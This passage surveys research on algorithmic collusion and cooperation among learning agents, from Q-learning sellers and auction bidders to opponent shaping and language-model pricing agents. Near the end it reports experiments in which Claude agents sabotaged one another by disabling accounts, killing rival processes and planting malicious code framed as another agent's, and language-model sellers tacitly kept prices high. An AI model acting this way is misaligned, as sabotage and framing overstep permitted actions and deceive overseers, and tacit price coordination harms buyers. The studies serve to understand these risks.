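In the opinion column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, but Dou and colleagues' paper rules out any agreement or intent. This objection does not challenge the simulated profits. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Traders must earn more than in the one-period equilibrium, and each must be able to gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. They acknowledge that over-pruning may not count as collusion in the narrower sense that Calvano and colleagues use.

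### Market makers, shared errors and bubbles

*Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022) studies several Q-learners acting as market makers. Each quotes a price at which it buys a security and a higher price at which it sells it. The gap is its margin, and customers trade less when the gap is wide. Even without memory, the agents can reach profits above the competitive level. The paper calls this "cooperation" and avoids the legal term "collusion". It adds that market makers may reach such outcomes much faster than online shops because they can interact millions of times in a short period.

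Markets can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are naive, but the argument for this assumes that their errors are independent, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). Agents that learn from similar data or run on the same model may make the same errors. In over-pruning, for example, every agent errs towards caution, so their mistakes do not cancel out.

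Traders that plan ahead may coordinate on aggressive trading instead of restraint. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* models a market in which some investors buy after prices have risen and sell after they have fallen. Informed speculators can exploit these investors by buying together, which raises the price and attracts them. The speculators then sell together at the higher price. They can also do the reverse and push the price too low. Other traders would normally profit by betting against such a bubble, but in the model they face constraints.

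Goldstein (2026), describing joint work with Dou and Ji, reports that planning algorithms learn to coordinate on such price paths. The bubbles end in crash-like reversals, and prices become more volatile. In the earlier model, a new asset replaced the old one every period, so traders had no future price to manipulate. Whether learning traders hold back or create bubbles thus depends partly on how long the asset lasts. So far, the evidence comes from models and simulations, not trading records.

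### Auctions

The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid in a first-price auction, or the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had Q-learners bid repeatedly in both. The agents learned to bid well below what the item was worth to them in first-price auctions, much as a bidding cartel would, but not in second-price auctions.

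Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the difference to the strength of the incentive to outbid a rival by the smallest possible step. Suppose the item is worth 1 to each of two bidders, bids go up in steps of 0.05, and both have just bid 0.20. In a first-price auction, the best reply to 0.20 is 0.25, which wins for certain and earns 0.75. A bid of 0.95 would also win but earn only 0.05. Each bidder therefore has a reason to stay close to the other's low bid, and both can return to low bids after a period of experimentation.

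In a second-price auction, every bid from 0.25 upwards beats a rival bid of 0.20 and earns the same 0.80, so a bidder has no reason to prefer 0.25 to 0.95. If one bidder drifts up to 0.95, the other's low bids stop winning, and the two have no comparable way back to low bids.

Bidding in first-price auctions became more competitive when the agents were told the lowest bid that would have won. Google introduced this kind of feedback when it switched its advertising auctions to the first-price format. If a bidder values an item at 1, loses with a bid of 0.20 and is told that 0.55 would have won, it can calculate that it missed a profit of 0.45. The feedback allows counterfactual updating, which also lowered prices among Q-learning sellers and removed over-pruning among traders.

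### Electricity

Electricity markets usually have only a few sellers, who bid against each other repeatedly. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulates four power plants on a network with seven locations. Each plant submits a price schedule that starts at its true cost and rises with output, and its agent chooses the slope. The operator selects the cheapest combination of output that meets demand without overloading any line. The price at each location is the cost of supplying one more unit there.

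The agents saw all seven prices and their own sales and profits, but not their rivals' bids, a setting economists call imperfect public monitoring. They trained for 100,000 rounds with a deep reinforcement learning method. During training, the networks that evaluated their bids could use information about the whole market, so the agents did not learn fully independently. After training, each agent bid on its own.

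Seredyński and Tsaousoglou simulated 18 settings, with or without limits on the transmission lines, at three levels of demand and with three degrees of difference between the plants' costs. Prices were only modestly above the competitive level without line limits and much higher with them. This is because, without limits, any three of the four plants can meet demand. Together the four can supply 157 megawatts, the largest can supply 42, and total demand is at most 96. When a line is full, some locations may depend on a single plant, which can then charge a high price without its rivals' cooperation.

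To separate this market power from tacit collusion, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou selected the three settings that looked most suspicious and applied three criteria to each:

- **Punishment.** They made one plant bid for maximum current profit. Its rivals should lower their bids, reduce its profit and later return to their old bids.
- **Short-sightedness.** They trained the agents again with very little memory and a very low discount factor. Collusion should become harder to learn, and bids should fall.
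- **Unused deviations.** They let the plants take turns choosing the most profitable current bid. Profits should rise at first and then drop below the level the agents had learned to sustain.

The researchers simulated 18 settings and tested three of them for tacit collusion. They judged that the two with low demand met all three criteria and the one with medium demand met none. These results don't show how common tacit collusion is, because the researchers chose the three settings for being suspicious and did not test the other 15.

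The result for short-sightedness is also weaker than it seems. Bids did not consistently fall when the agents lost their memory and patience. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou counted the criterion as met because punishment disappeared, but agents could hardly punish a deviation they cannot remember. The persistently high bids suggest that line limits account for much of the high prices even in these two settings. The third criterion does not test punishment either, since profits can follow the same path whenever agents happen to reach an outcome more profitable than competition.

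The punishment test is more convincing. In both low-demand settings, rivals lowered their bids, which made the deviation less profitable, and then returned to their old bids. In one setting, only two of the three rivals responded. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that the third could leave the costly punishment to the other two because their response was sufficient.

### Where learning agents mostly compete

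*Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024) studies public procurement, in which the lowest bidder wins a contract. Each firm chooses between a fair bid and a high bid, which is α times the fair one. With two equal firms, a contract worth 1, a fair bid of 0.5 and α = 1.3, each firm gets 0.325 on average if both bid high and 0.25 if both bid fairly. If only one bids fairly, it gets 0.5 and the other gets nothing. Stronger firms make lower fair bids, and weaker firms have more to gain by undercutting.

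Sadoune and colleagues tested several reinforcement learning methods and found that the lowest-price rule generally resists tacit coordination. When coordination did occur, it relied heavily on self-reinforcing trends.

The payoffs help to explain this. A firm that undercuts gains 54% here, compared with 9% in the pricing game with prices of 1.473 and 1.925. A firm that bids high alone earns nothing, so it loses profit when it tries to restore cooperation. Under Waltman and Kaymak's condition, agents without memory would cooperate only if α were above 3. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if α is below 2, so their agents would always compete in it.

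The lowest-price rule does not guarantee competition by itself. In Klein's pricing game, the cheaper seller also serves the whole market, and prices stayed high. First-price auctions use the same rule with the roles of buyer and seller reversed, and bidders there learned to bid low. The procurement game probably had a different result partly because its firms have only two possible bids, so they cannot undercut each other in small steps as real firms can.

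In the markets with weak effects, an agent soon learns how much it loses by competing less. In procurement, a supplier that bids high while its rivals bid low earns nothing. In a second-price auction, a bidder facing a low rival bid can raise its own bid without paying more, and in a first-price auction with feedback, a losing bidder can calculate what it missed. Power plants also compete more when there are no transmission limits, because rivals can replace the output that any one of them withholds.

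But more information does not always increase competition. The traders in the low-noise market could hold back together only because they saw the last price. Publishing the winning bid shows bidders what they would have needed to bid to win, but it could also help bidders with memory notice and punish a rival that stops cooperating.

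## Learning to cooperate in social dilemmas

Two sellers who keep prices high have solved a prisoner's dilemma at their customers' expense. In other settings, people would like artificial agents to solve such dilemmas. Crews that share a fishery, for example, all do better in the long run if each catches less than it could. In early experiments, independent learners mostly failed to hold back in this way.

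### Dilemmas that unfold over time

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates or defects with a single choice. A fishing crew cooperates through the way it fishes over a whole season, so it has to learn how to hold back as well as whether to. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies games in which cooperation likewise takes many actions. The agents move around a grid and see only part of it, and "cooperate" and "defect" describe their policies rather than single moves.

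To find out whether such a game is a social dilemma, the researchers pair cooperative and defecting policies and record the average rewards. Let R be the reward to each agent if both cooperate and P the reward if both defect. If only one defects, it gets T and its partner gets S. The game is a social dilemma if

- R > P and R > S,
- 2R > T + S, so that cooperating beats taking turns at exploiting each other, and
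- T > R (agents defect out of greed), P > S (they defect out of fear), or both.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and each apple grows back after a delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is out of the game for a while. The shooter earns no points for the hits but has the apples to itself until its rival returns. Leibo and colleagues trained independent deep Q-networks on the game for 40 million steps. The agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful, because an agent that cannot collect all the apples gains nothing by removing its rival.

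In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and a capture pays more if both are close by. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when they could share it from farther away.

Both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, yet larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn, which a payoff table does not show. They explain that aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

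More patient agents defected more in both games, whereas more patient Q-learning sellers usually charged higher prices. In Gathering, an agent spends time shooting its rival and collects the extra apples later, so patience makes aggression more attractive. A high discount factor therefore favours behaviour whose rewards come late, whether or not it is cooperative.

### Sharing a resource

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) let a larger group of independent deep Q-networks harvest apples from a shared orchard. The chance that an apple grows back in a given step depends on how many others are left nearby: 10% with more than four, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. A picked apple therefore takes about 10 steps to return in a dense patch and about 100 in a sparse one. If agents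 strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the 1,000-step episode ends. Agents can again fire a beam, which removes another agent for 25 steps.

An individual agent's reward says little about how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures:

- **Efficiency** is the total reward of all agents per step.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' rewards. It is 1 if all N agents earn the same and 1/N if one agent earns everything.
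- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500, and a group that strips the orchard early scores much lower.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents that are not in a time-out.

Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered around picking the apples they came across and learned not to use the beam. Efficiency was close to the highest level it would reach. Then the agents became good at harvesting and depleted the orchard. At the low point, the trees were bare by about halfway through each episode, and the agents collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 episodes, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original level.

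However, the agents had learned to shoot one another rather than to harvest with restraint. They started doing this when apples became scarce and shooting gave them an advantage, and later did it even when apples were more plentiful. With many agents in time-out, fewer were harvesting and the trees could recover. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the time-out beam, harvesting remained much less sustainable. Efficiency and sustainability alone would have suggested that the group had learned to cooperate, but the peace measure fell as agents spent more time in time-out.

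In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably, while the rest stripped most of the remaining map. On maps where walls left each region with a single entrance, all agents could fire, and the first to learn to guard a region took a large share of the apples for a long time. In one case, where some regions were richer than others, the other agents never caught up. Private control thus protected the resource but made rewards less equal.

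Becoming more skilled made the orchard agents worse off, whereas Q-learning sellers often end up better off together. Both situations are social dilemmas, so the payoffs do not explain the difference. Each seller sees exactly what its rival did and can respond with a single price in the next period. An orchard agent sees only nearby agents, and the damage from overharvesting appears much later and affects everyone.

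### Rewarding fairness

One remedy is to change what the agents want. Rewarding an agent for its partner's payoff, which helped in the stag hunt, is the simplest version. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, instead gave agents a dislike of unequal outcomes, based on a model that economists use to explain generosity and punishment in laboratory games. In each step, agent i receives

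r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents. Here r_i is its ordinary reward, and e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older ones gradually fade. The α term is a penalty for having less than others, which the researchers compare to envy. The β term is a penalty for having more, which they compare to guilt. They obtained the strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

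Suppose one of five agents has a running total of 10 and the others each have 2. If the agent that is ahead feels guilt, it loses 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 in that step. An envious agent with a total of 2 loses 5/4 × 8 = 10. The guilt weight is small, but the penalty recurs in every step until the reward has faded. If running totals fade by 2.5% per step, an agent that stays ahead loses about 0.05 × 40 = 2 over time for each apple it picks, more than the 1 point the apple brings.

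Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents. In Harvest, which resembles the orchard above, agents could fine each other. A fine took 1 point from the sender and 50 from the recipient. In Cleanup, apples grew only if agents removed waste from a river. Cleaning brought no reward, so each agent did better if others did it. Ordinary agents failed to cooperate in both games.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents consistently removed large amounts of waste and the group's total reward rose considerably. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning gives the others more apples. Envy did not help there, because a fine does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt improved results only slightly, while envy improved them much more. A single envious agent was enough, because it fined the others when they took too much. This preserved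 the orchard, but the fines used up a huge amount of the reward.

The extra reward helped mainly because it came early. Overharvesting benefits an agent immediately but harms it later, and learning algorithms have difficulty connecting the later harm to the overharvesting. Envy and guilt change agents' rewards while the overharvesting is still going on. When the researchers delayed the extra reward, its benefit disappeared.

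Guilty agents are easy to exploit. A few of them would clean the river for selfish agents that never join in, so guilty agents needed to make up a large part of the group.

### Rewarding reciprocity

An agent that returns good for good and harm for harm is harder to exploit. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, but in a grid game there is no single action to copy. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore trained "imitators" to match how nice another agent had been. An imitator receives its ordinary reward plus a term proportional to

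−(own niceness − other agent's niceness)².

The researchers either defined niceness by hand, for example as the amount of waste an agent had recently removed, or let the imitator learn it. In the learned version, a neural network estimates how much each of the other agent's actions changes the imitator's expected future reward, and niceness is a discounted sum of these changes.

They checked the learned version in a game called Coins. Picking up any coin earns an agent 1 point, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The network gave an average value of −0.35 to taking the imitator's coins and almost exactly zero to taking one's own, so it had learned which action was harmful without anyone labelling it.

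A purely selfish learner played with one imitator in Coins and with four in Cleanup and Harvest. In all three games, total rewards were higher than when all agents were selfish. In Cleanup, the selfish agent periodically went to the river and the imitators followed, so cleaning increased its own reward. Eccles and colleagues then let several copies of this trained agent learn together without imitators, and the copies quickly stopped cleaning. Their cooperation had depended on how the imitators responded, just as enforced collusion depends on how a rival responds to a price cut.

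The learned version of the method requires both agents to have the same actions and payoffs, because the imitator uses the same network to judge its own behaviour and its partner's. In Coins, it also performed worse than an earlier planning method by Lerer and Peysakhovich, which switches between a fully cooperative and a fully defecting policy. Eccles and colleagues suspect that a sharp switch teaches the partner more clearly than a gradual adjustment.

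### Shaping what the other agent learns

Envy, guilt and reciprocity all require a designer to add something to the agent's reward. Opponent shaping instead leaves the reward selfish and changes how the agent learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced it as LOLA in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define two agents' strategies, such as their probabilities of cooperating, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner moves in the direction that raises its own payoff while the other's strategy stays the same:

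θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁,

where δ is the step size. But agent 2 is learning too. If it is an ordinary learner with step size η, its next step is

Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

The size and direction of this step depend on θ₁, because agent 1's behaviour determines what pays for agent 2. A LOLA agent therefore maximises its payoff after agent 2's next step, which for small steps is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

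Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the direction in which agent 1 should move. Foerster and colleagues simplify by treating the last factor, ∂V₁/∂θ₂, as constant. The LOLA rule is then

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ × [ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ ].

The added term multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's strategy by how much agent 1 can influence that change.

### Why shaping leads to tit-for-tat

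*LOQA* (2024), which presents a later shaping method, uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does.

Suppose Alice and Bob play repeatedly but remember nothing. If Bob cooperates with probability b, his payoff falls at a rate of 1 as b increases, whatever Alice does. She therefore cannot influence what he learns, so the term LOLA adds is zero and LOLA agents defect like any others.

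Now let Alice remember Bob's last action. She cooperates with probability c after he defected and c + r after he cooperated, so r measures how strongly she responds to him. Bob still cooperates with probability b. Their average payoffs per round are

V_A = −2 − (c + rb) + 2b

V_B = −2 − b + 2(c + rb).

Bob's payoff now changes with b at a rate of 2r − 1, so he learns to cooperate if r is above 1/2 and to defect if it is below. The table shows which way Alice moves each of her two numbers.

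| | Ordinary learning | Added by LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| c (cooperation after Bob defects) | −1 | 0 |
| r (response to Bob's cooperation) | −b | 2η(2 − r) |

Under both rules Alice lowers c, because cooperating with a defector lowers her payoff by 1 and doesn't affect what Bob learns. An ordinary learner also lowers r, since responding to Bob's cooperation means cooperating more often, which lowers her payoff. Bob then learns to defect, and both end up with −2. But suppose Alice uses LOLA with η = 1 and starts at r = 0 while Bob cooperates half the time. Ordinary learning lowers r at a rate of 0.5, while LOLA's added term raises it at a rate of 4. Once r passes 1/2, Bob begins to cooperate more. Alice ends up at c = 0 and r = 1, which is tit-for-tat, and both get −1.

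The result depends on η, the size of the learning step Alice expects Bob to take. When Bob always cooperates, she keeps r at 1 only if η is above 1/2. If she expects him to learn more slowly, the immediate gain from defecting outweighs the effect on his next step.

Foerster and colleagues ran 50 training runs in which both agents could remember the previous round. Pairs of ordinary learners mostly defected and got about −2 per round, while pairs of LOLA agents played something close to tit-for-tat. Results were similar but noisier when the agents had to estimate the derivatives from play. LOLA agents also earned more than the ordinary learners they played against, and had the highest average payoff in a tournament of learning algorithms.

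Independent learners sometimes learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Many of the Q-learners that den Boer and colleagues trained in the two-price game learned the strategy win-stay, lose-shift. These learners explored for a long time and stored a separate value for each situation. Foerster and colleagues' ordinary learners instead followed the slope of their payoff from a random starting point, where retaliation is usually too weak to make cooperation worthwhile.

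A shaping agent is still selfish, and it can do better than tit-for-tat against a partner that simply adapts. With c = 0 and r = 0.6, Bob does better the more he cooperates. If he always cooperates, Alice gets −0.6 and Bob gets −1.8, only slightly more than the −2 he would get from mutual defection. Press and Dyson described such strategies in 2012, and researchers call them extortion.

### Where LOLA fails

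*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists three limitations of LOLA. The agent must know how its partner learns, it needs second derivatives that are very noisy when estimated from play, and it considers only the partner's next learning step.

Each LOLA agent also assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which *COLA* (2022) points out is wrong when the partner uses LOLA too. According to *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), both agents then push ahead, each expecting the other to give way. They can even move away from a point where ordinary learners would stay, because the term LOLA adds need not be zero there.

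That paper's method mixes LOLA with a more stable rule in which each agent anticipates its partner's next step but does not try to influence it. This gives strong guarantees of convergence. COLA is designed to make each agent's assumption about the other's update consistent with the other's actual update.

Another approach, Model-Free Opponent Shaping, does not use the partner's learning rule. The shaping agent plays an episode, lets the partner update its strategy, and treats the episode and update together as one move in a much longer game. By applying ordinary reinforcement learning to this longer game, the agent can learn how its present behaviour affects the partner many updates later. The drawback is that the partner must learn quickly while the shaping agent watches and adapts slowly.

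*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a more recent method, Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025. It relies on advantages, which measure how much better an action turns out for an agent than its average prospects in that situation. With two agents, agent 1 replaces its own advantage A₁ by

A₁ + βγ × (discounted sum of A₁ over earlier steps) × A₂,

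where γ is the discount factor and β the strength of shaping. If the interaction has gone well for agent 1, the sum is positive and the agent learns to favour actions that also help its partner. If it has gone badly, the sign flips. Take β = 1, γ = 0.9 and an action that costs agent 1 one point and brings its partner two. After a good history with a sum of 2, the action counts as −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 2 = 2.6, and after an equally bad one as −4.6. The formula therefore rewards reciprocity without second derivatives. Researchers can insert it into PPO and use it with more than two agents, continuous actions and incomplete information.

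### Working out who the partner is

Cooperation may not require a special shaping rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning on a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. The agents were neural networks that took the whole history of the current game as input, so they could change their behaviour during a game without changing their parameters.

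Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. Five probabilities defined each fixed strategy, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent received no information about which kind of partner it faced.

Over ten training runs, agents trained in this way converged to cooperation. This held for a standard actor-critic method and for a new method in which the agent predicts how the game will continue and favours actions with better predicted outcomes. Two changes to the training made the agents defect instead:

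- Weis and colleagues told each agent at the start of the game who its partner was.
- They removed the fixed strategies, so agents trained only against another learner.

They then used the new method to study each step of the process separately. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to recognise its partner's strategy within a game and switch to the best reply. When they froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned extortion, since a partner that looks for the best reply can be led into cooperating on bad terms. Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within games and then, as the parameters adjusted, from one game to the next. Meulemans and colleagues had described the same sequence in 2025 for agents built explicitly to shape others.

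This explains why knowing the partner's identity destroyed cooperation. An agent that knows whom it faces has no need to adapt during the game, so its partner has no adaptation to influence. The experiment without fixed strategies is harder to interpret because it also left out the initial training on games between such strategies. All of these results come from one game with two actions, and recognising a strategy in a grid game or a market is much harder.

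### When cooperation becomes collusion

The pricing game with prices of 1.473 and 1.925 is also a prisoner's dilemma. By the measures used for the orchard, two sellers succeed when they learn to charge 1.925, because efficiency rises from 0.446 to 0.675 per period and equality stays at 1.

These measures leave out the buyers. For this demand function, economists measure the buyers' benefit as

0.25 × ln[ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ].

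Consumer surplus falls from 0.715 to 0.327 when both prices rise from 1.473 to 1.925. The buyers lose 0.388, about 1.7 times the 0.229 that the sellers together gain. Unlike these buyers, everyone affected by the river in Cleanup is a player.

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, build this difference into their definition of collusion. They call strategies collusive if the threat of punishment keeps players to them and a third party ends up worse off than in the one-period Nash equilibrium. Imitators that stop cleaning when others stop would not be colluding, because they harm no outsider. Applying the definition requires knowing who the outsiders are, and the agents' behaviour may not reveal this. For example, boats that land fewer fish could be protecting the stock or driving up the price.

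Most of the methods above would probably raise prices if sellers used them. A reward that gives equal weight to both sellers' profits makes each seller maximise joint profit. Guilt has a similar effect, because a seller that is ahead of its only rival values its own profit at 1 − β and the rival's at β. With β = 1/2, it too maximises joint profit. In the two-price game, a weight of about 0.12 on the rival's profit is enough to make undercutting unattractive. But a firm has no obvious reason to reward its software for a rival's profits, and if it did, it would be hard to call the high prices unintended.

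Opponent shaping is more worrying because it serves the firm's own profit. Suppose a seller charges 1.473 after its rival charges 1.473, and charges 1.925 half the time after its rival charges 1.925. A rival that always charges 1.925 then earns 0.228 per period, slightly more than the 0.223 it would earn by always charging 1.473. The shaping seller earns 0.353, more than the 0.337 from full cooperation, and buyers face at least one high price in every period. Training against many different partners could also have this effect. A firm might train this way for an innocent reason, because agents trained with a single rival perform poorly against unfamiliar ones.

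Nobody appears to have tested opponent-shaping learners in a pricing game. The nearest experiments used fixed rules. *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018) reports laboratory experiments in which people chose how much to produce while competing against an extortion algorithm, adapted from strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The algorithm made limiting output the most profitable reply for its human rival. Over time, supply fell, collusion increased and total welfare declined. A language model that Tran and Yu trained against a seller playing tit-for-tat likewise learned to charge about the monopoly price. A selfish learner can learn to keep prices high if its rival's responses make that profitable, but in both experiments the researchers wrote the rule for those responses. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that, in theory, a seller can also raise prices by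 planning around a rival that uses a no-regret learning algorithm. It is still unclear whether two sellers that try to shape each other would reach high prices when they can choose among many prices and see each other's learning only through noisy profits.

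## Language-model agents in markets

A firm can also leave its pricing to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The firm describes the market in ordinary words, and the model replies with a price. In most experiments, researchers only prompt the model. Its parameters stay fixed, and it can learn about the market only from the price history and its own notes, which each prompt includes. In other experiments, researchers also train the model by reinforcement learning on the profits it earns. Unlike a Q-learner, a language model starts with information about prices and competitors from the text it was originally trained on, even without this further training.

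### Two prompted sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), GPT-4 agents set both prices in the two-seller pricing game. The experiment lasted 300 periods, and the prompt asked each agent to maximise long-run profit, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026). The agents could not communicate, but each saw recent results and the short plans and insights it had written for itself. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and how far they rose depended on seemingly innocuous wording in the prompt.

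Fish and colleagues suggest that the agents kept prices high to avoid a price war. The agents' plans mention this risk, and each agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous one. The researchers also restarted agents with implanted plans.

Even a seller that maximises only current profit partly follows its rival's price cuts, so the pattern in the prices is weak evidence. Tran and Yu repeated the experiment with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, and told it that only the current period counted. A threat of future losses should not deter such a seller, yet its prices also followed its rival's.

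### Four sellers and four model families

Competing firms may well buy their software from different companies. Lee therefore tested a market with four sellers and four models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Lee used each provider's cheapest model and set its reasoning to the lowest available level. The prompt gave the agents their cost and the allowed prices, from 0 to 5, but not the demand function. It did not mention undercutting or coordination.

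With four sellers, each seller earns 0.08 at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05. A seller that drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, so undercutting is far more tempting than with two sellers.

Lee ran each of eleven combinations of models 20 times, with 200 periods per run. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

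| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
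| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

A low profit index can result from overpricing as well as from competition. In 14 of the 20 runs with four GPT sellers, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that most buyers left the market. Buyers were worse off on average than under a monopoly.

The models differed most in their opening prices. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Both then lowered their prices, and during the first 30 periods they responded to about half of all new undercuts with a price cut. After that they did so only about a fifth of the time, so prices tended to stay where they were. Because Gemini started at the highest price and stopped cutting at the highest price, pairing it with Claude or DeepSeek led to higher profits than the average of the two single-model markets. Pairing Claude with DeepSeek led to lower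 profits than the average of their single-model markets.

Gemini raised prices, but other models profited more from this. In its markets with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The lower price gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee reports the same order in the market with one seller of each kind, except that Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek, at 0.16 against 0.12. Economists know this pattern from markets with a price leader, where followers charge a little less and take the leader's customers.

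The evidence about mixing models is weaker than the evidence about individual models. Across all runs, the profit index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Lee's main test, no single mixture had a significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT's disruptive effect is much clearer, because only 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of 120 without them.

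Lee did not force price cuts, so the experiment does not show directly what kept prices high. Punishment seems an unlikely explanation, since Gemini and Claude ignored most undercuts once the market had settled. But a seller that ignores an undercut of a few cents might still respond to a large one.

### Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, published experiments in which groups of Claude agents failed to coordinate, colluded and sabotaged one another. The collusion and the sabotage occurred in separate experiments. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) argues that harmless quirks of single agents can add up to unwanted results in a group.

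thespacelab.tv's *Anthropic Claude AI Agents Started a Turf War and Sabotaged Each Other* (2026) describes the sabotage experiment. Three copies of the same model had four hours to convert one shared program into another programming language. Each had instructions to use a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They undid each other's work, then disabled accounts, shut down rival processes and planted malicious code that seemed to come from another agent. Some eventually realised that their instructions conflicted, removed the code and asked for a human to step in. One model, Mythos 5, ended 98% of the tested conflicts in a truce. Because the researchers had given the agents incompatible tasks, the experiment is evidence about how conflicts escalate, not about agents that share a goal or compete on price.

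In the pricing games, agents coordinated around price floors even when they could not communicate directly. They did so through public signals, according to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of the research. Such a floor need not depend on threats, because copies of one model may choose the same number, as Lee's Gemini sellers did when they all opened at 3.00. 冷眸 also reports that similar agents overcrowded shared resources because they made nearly the same decisions, like the ten firms that all entered a market after the same news.

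### How to tell punishment from habit

Tran and Yu used the audit described earlier for Q-learners to test whether language models enforce high prices. The audit compares a running market with a copy in which they force one seller to change its price. The copy includes the agents' histories, their notes and the random numbers that will influence their next answers. A rival that matches a price cut in full has a response of 1 per unit of the cut, far more than the response of a seller that only maximises current profit.

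The method works only if the two versions would otherwise stay the same. In trials without a forced change, the agents' answers agreed in 94–98% of cases when Tran and Yu ran the model themselves, but in only 23–45% when they used OpenAI's service. The results for OpenAI's models are therefore less precise.

Three further checks help to interpret the response:

- **Placebos** are agents that cannot collude, such as a lone trader or a seller that cares only about the current period. If they produce the same outcome, collusion is not needed to explain it.
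- **Changes of currency** multiply all costs and prices by ten. The competitive and monopoly prices then rise tenfold too, so sellers in any equilibrium keep the same price index. If the index changes, the sellers are following a rule of thumb.
- **Known punishers** show whether the audit can detect punishment. Besides the Q-learners, Tran and Yu tested a language model with instructions to answer price cuts, and the audit found that it did.

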